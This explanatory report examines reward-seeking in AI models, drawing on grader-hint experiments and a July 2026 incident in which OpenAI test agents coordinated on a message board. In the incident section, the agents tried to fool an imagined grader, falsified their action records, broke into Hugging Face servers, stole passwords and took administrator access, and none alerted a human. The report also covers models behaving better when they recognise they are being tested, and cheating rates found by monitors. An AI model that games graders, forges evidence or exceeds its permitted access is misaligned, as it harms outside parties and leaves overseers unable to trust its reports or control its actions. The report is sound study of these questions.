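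The evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend over time comes from training a single model. The documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the models did not always recall them. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew only a little or the results were mixed. The models also had very little power. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader wanted, but not whether it was present. So we know the late checkpoint was honest when it thought honesty would earn reward, but we don't know what it would do if it thought nobody was grading it.

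Models newer than o3 show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 had internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity representing the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward in training. The model must therefore have been using that information, though perhaps only to work out what a vague task required.

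### Reward for its own sake?

None of these experiments shows whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer that performs well to protect some other goal would also follow the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the same team, acknowledges that the results fit both explanations, but considers it more likely that current models simply try to please the grader. In a later analysis, Redwood Research argues that the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent, though it increasingly resembles an interest in doing well in training and tests.

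In response to the number-choosing test, one researcher argued that a schemer would be foolish to grab an obvious reward in a toy problem, because doing so would reveal its misalignment for no benefit. The reply was that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had never been penalized for openly pursuing reward. Developers also rarely retrain a model heavily because of one small lapse, so even a schemer could take the reward at little risk. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the test can't rule out scheming. A desire for reward is still the simpler explanation, because scheming requires a second goal, for which there is no other evidence.

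The finished version of o3 followed the reward hints less often than the late checkpoint, so safety training evidently helped. The researchers disagree about how much of the improvement was genuine, because o3 often recognises when it is being tested and then behaves better. Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeker may learn from safety training only that graders want good behaviour in certain situations. It would then behave well wherever it expected a grader, and developers would find it harder to distinguish it from a model that shared their goals.

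## The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The models in those experiments could alter a score or break a promise, but could do little else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did far more. An agent here is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself with software tools, sometimes for days. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

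The most detailed study of what the agents pursued is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' records. OpenAI published its own explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, the same day as METR's report.

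### A test that many agents could not pass

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to get a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, nobody can reach the flag through the known flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

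About 95 per cent of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note asking for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the study he worked on, says that they found a universal cheat within four hours. It looked like a complete answer because it let them calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

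The agents could have submitted the flag and received full marks, because OpenAI's grader checked nothing else. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this second check, which did not exist. They tried to replace the programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading.

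This work led the agents to break into Hugging Face, which they hoped held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might show how the grader worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. None of this improved their scores.

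### What they wrote about their reasons

METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the break-in during the hour when recruitment peaked, and label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
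| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also picked a main reason for each agent. For about 60 it was the grader, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records.

OpenAI first explained the break-in differently. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that in July the company described models fixated on finding a solution. In its August technical report, OpenAI still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". But in an article published the same day, it calls the behaviour "metagaming", meaning that the agents reasoned about how the test worked to score higher. The article also says that many of them had found the correct flag days before.

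The two explanations overlap, because a genuine solution would have satisfied the imagined check, and so an agent worried about the grader had a reason to look for one. METR thinks many of the agents looking for records wanted them for a purpose other than copying an answer, since many were already confident that their task had no genuine solution.

### Were they reward-seekers?

The best evidence that the agents were pursuing what they were selected for is that they avoided seeing the calculated flags. They called an agent "poisoned" if the flag had appeared in its records, because they expected the grader to notice and fail it. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. An agent that knew the flag could still have broken into the program properly later, so the only reason to avoid seeing the flag was the grader.

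Some agents also weighed risks to their score quite precisely. One had set up an experiment on the grader to run after it submitted its work. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its result, so it removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

The agents' mistake about the grader is not evidence against this reading. An agent that wants a high score can still do a lot of useless work if it misunderstands its grader, just as a ruler who wanted descendants could neglect his daughters if he thought descent ran only through sons.

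Another possibility is that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks and went too far. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they became more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. An incident in May fits this reading well. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and it tried to get around its restrictions to fetch them, apparently because the job required them.

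But in July many agents wanted to forge evidence that they had solved a task they believed to be impossible. Forgery produces the score without finishing the task. If an agent understood its task as passing the test, though, wanting to finish the task and wanting the score are nearly the same motive. An agent with the intended goal would have reported that the task could not be done.

Curiosity clearly played some part, since 44 of the 100 agents were exploring whatever turned up. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers thought other agents' logs might be interesting even if all of those agents' attempts had failed. But curiosity does not explain why agents avoided looking at their own flags, or why they put so much of their effort into one grader. The agent that organised much of the work hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym programs. It seemed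 to lose interest once other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

The break-in spread through imitation. On the morning of July 11, about a fifth of the agents on the message board were taking part. One agent then showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and within hours more than 90 per cent had joined, many with little thought. One wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". Another stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

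Imitation can't explain why the first agents looked for passwords, but it does make the figure of 97 out of 100 weaker evidence, because the agents weren't 100 independent cases. The belief in a strict grader spread through the message board, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the same organiser.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Self-sacrifice is the behaviour that fits reward-seeking worst. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, because the results might show the others how to get past the grader. Agents that hesitated came under pressure, and one was told that its experiment "saves hundreds". Many volunteers had little time left or thought they were already poisoned, so they gave up less than it seems. One poisoned agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. After others urged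 it on, it decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

Hamilton's rule would explain this only if training added up the successes of all of a model's copies, which it normally doesn't. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so their relatedness was effectively 1, and the rule would favor giving up one task to save two others. But if training scores each attempt separately, an attempt that fails its own task gets no reward for helping the others.

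OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, where helping another agent presumably does earn reward. It believes the agents' habit of contacting one another without permission came from this training. Helpfulness to other agents therefore looks like a proxy that the models learned when it earned reward and kept even when it no longer did.

Cheating may have been partly a habit too. OpenAI reviewed the training that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. A model trained like this might start probing whenever it gets stuck, whether or not it is thinking about a score.

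The agents in the break-in were probably partial reward-seekers. They cared a great deal about what the grader would accept. It is hard to explain the effort they put into an imaginary check otherwise. But they also had habits of probing and cooperating that could lead them to act in ways that lowered their scores.

### How reliable is the written reasoning?

These conclusions depend heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. There is some reason to think the reasoning was candid. METR found no sign that the agents tried to disguise it, even though they went to great lengths to disguise their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contain actions that an agent had successfully faked as a test. The agents seem to have assumed that the grader would not read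 their reasoning.

An agent's reasoning can be candid and still be wrong about why it acted. METR notes that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and were acting on a vague hope of finding something useful. An agent that joins because everyone else is joining may write down the reason it has just read on the message board. Actions the agents took to their own disadvantage are better evidence of their motives, just as a ruler's choices are better evidence than his proclamations.

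The records were too long for the three analysts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had lied. They also did not have time to check the labels behind the table of reasons carefully.

METR also studied a selective sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the message board, and METR studied the ones that had used it. Judging the model by those agents is a little like judging kings by Moulay Ismail, since they may not be typical of the rest.

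OpenAI also set the dates and questions that the investigation covered, and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that, except where noted, no removal mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post about the report, called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and independence that plane crash investigators have.

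### Why this was not unchecked power

For a few days these agents had more freedom than anyone had meant to give them, and more control over another company's computers than most human intruders get. But each still expected a grader to judge its work. As long as an agent expects to be graded, a high score is useful to it for almost any aim. A reward-seeker wants the score for its own sake. An agent that wants to finish its task takes it as proof of success, and a schemer might want it so that developers will trust the model and use it more widely. All three have a reason to find out how the grader works.

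An Ottoman prince had to reach the capital before his brothers to take the throne, whether he wanted it for safety, glory or sons. His conduct on the way there therefore didn't show how he would rule.

Some of the agents' behavior was evidence against scheming. They rarely thought about hiding from people, and they were not discreet. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents had overloaded one of the company's own systems until it failed. A schemer protecting a long-term plan would probably have been more careful, though METR's searches could have missed a few careful agents.

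Some agents also held back when nobody was stopping them. One could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to because of the ethical risk. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person. A few refused to join the break-in. But such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

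The agents gained the most control over OpenAI's own systems on July 19, after the period that METR studied. According to OpenAI, they obtained full administrator access to a group of research computers that supported its virtual machines. The company's technical report adds that agents in one run that day, which used a different internal model, used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the service that had hosted the message board. So two models with different final training took administrator access when they found the opportunity.

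A reward-seeker might want such access because it could lead to control of the grading, but any agent that needed to pass might want it for the same reason. It would have been more informative to see what the agents did once their scores were safe and they had nothing left to gain from the grader, but OpenAI began shutting down the runs the same day.

### How often current models cheat

Agents from other companies also exceed their permitted scope. In a British government test that began on July 25, models did so 19 times, according to OpenAI. Another company's models were responsible for 17 of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on wider tests by the same government's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a forbidden action and then carry it out anyway.

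But models seem to differ enormously in how often they cheat. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) of the security startup Gray Swan gives rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model. A prediction about "AI" based on the model at one end of that range would be badly wrong about the model at the other.

The same model's behaviour can also vary this much between set-ups. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, neither of which the July agents had.

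These rates depend on what the testers count as cheating and how much of it they catch. In its own tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted scope. It uses an AI monitor to find these actions, and treats its figures as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss some.

Nor does a low rate reveal a motive, since a reward-seeker that expects graders to punish cheating would also cheat rarely.

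Even a rate of 0.8 per cent is high when a company runs agents by the thousand. If 300 agents each had that chance of cheating, independently of one another, the probability that at least one of them would cheat is

1 − 0.992³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

Real agents may not act independently. In July, one agent's request for help drew in more than fifty others within three hours.
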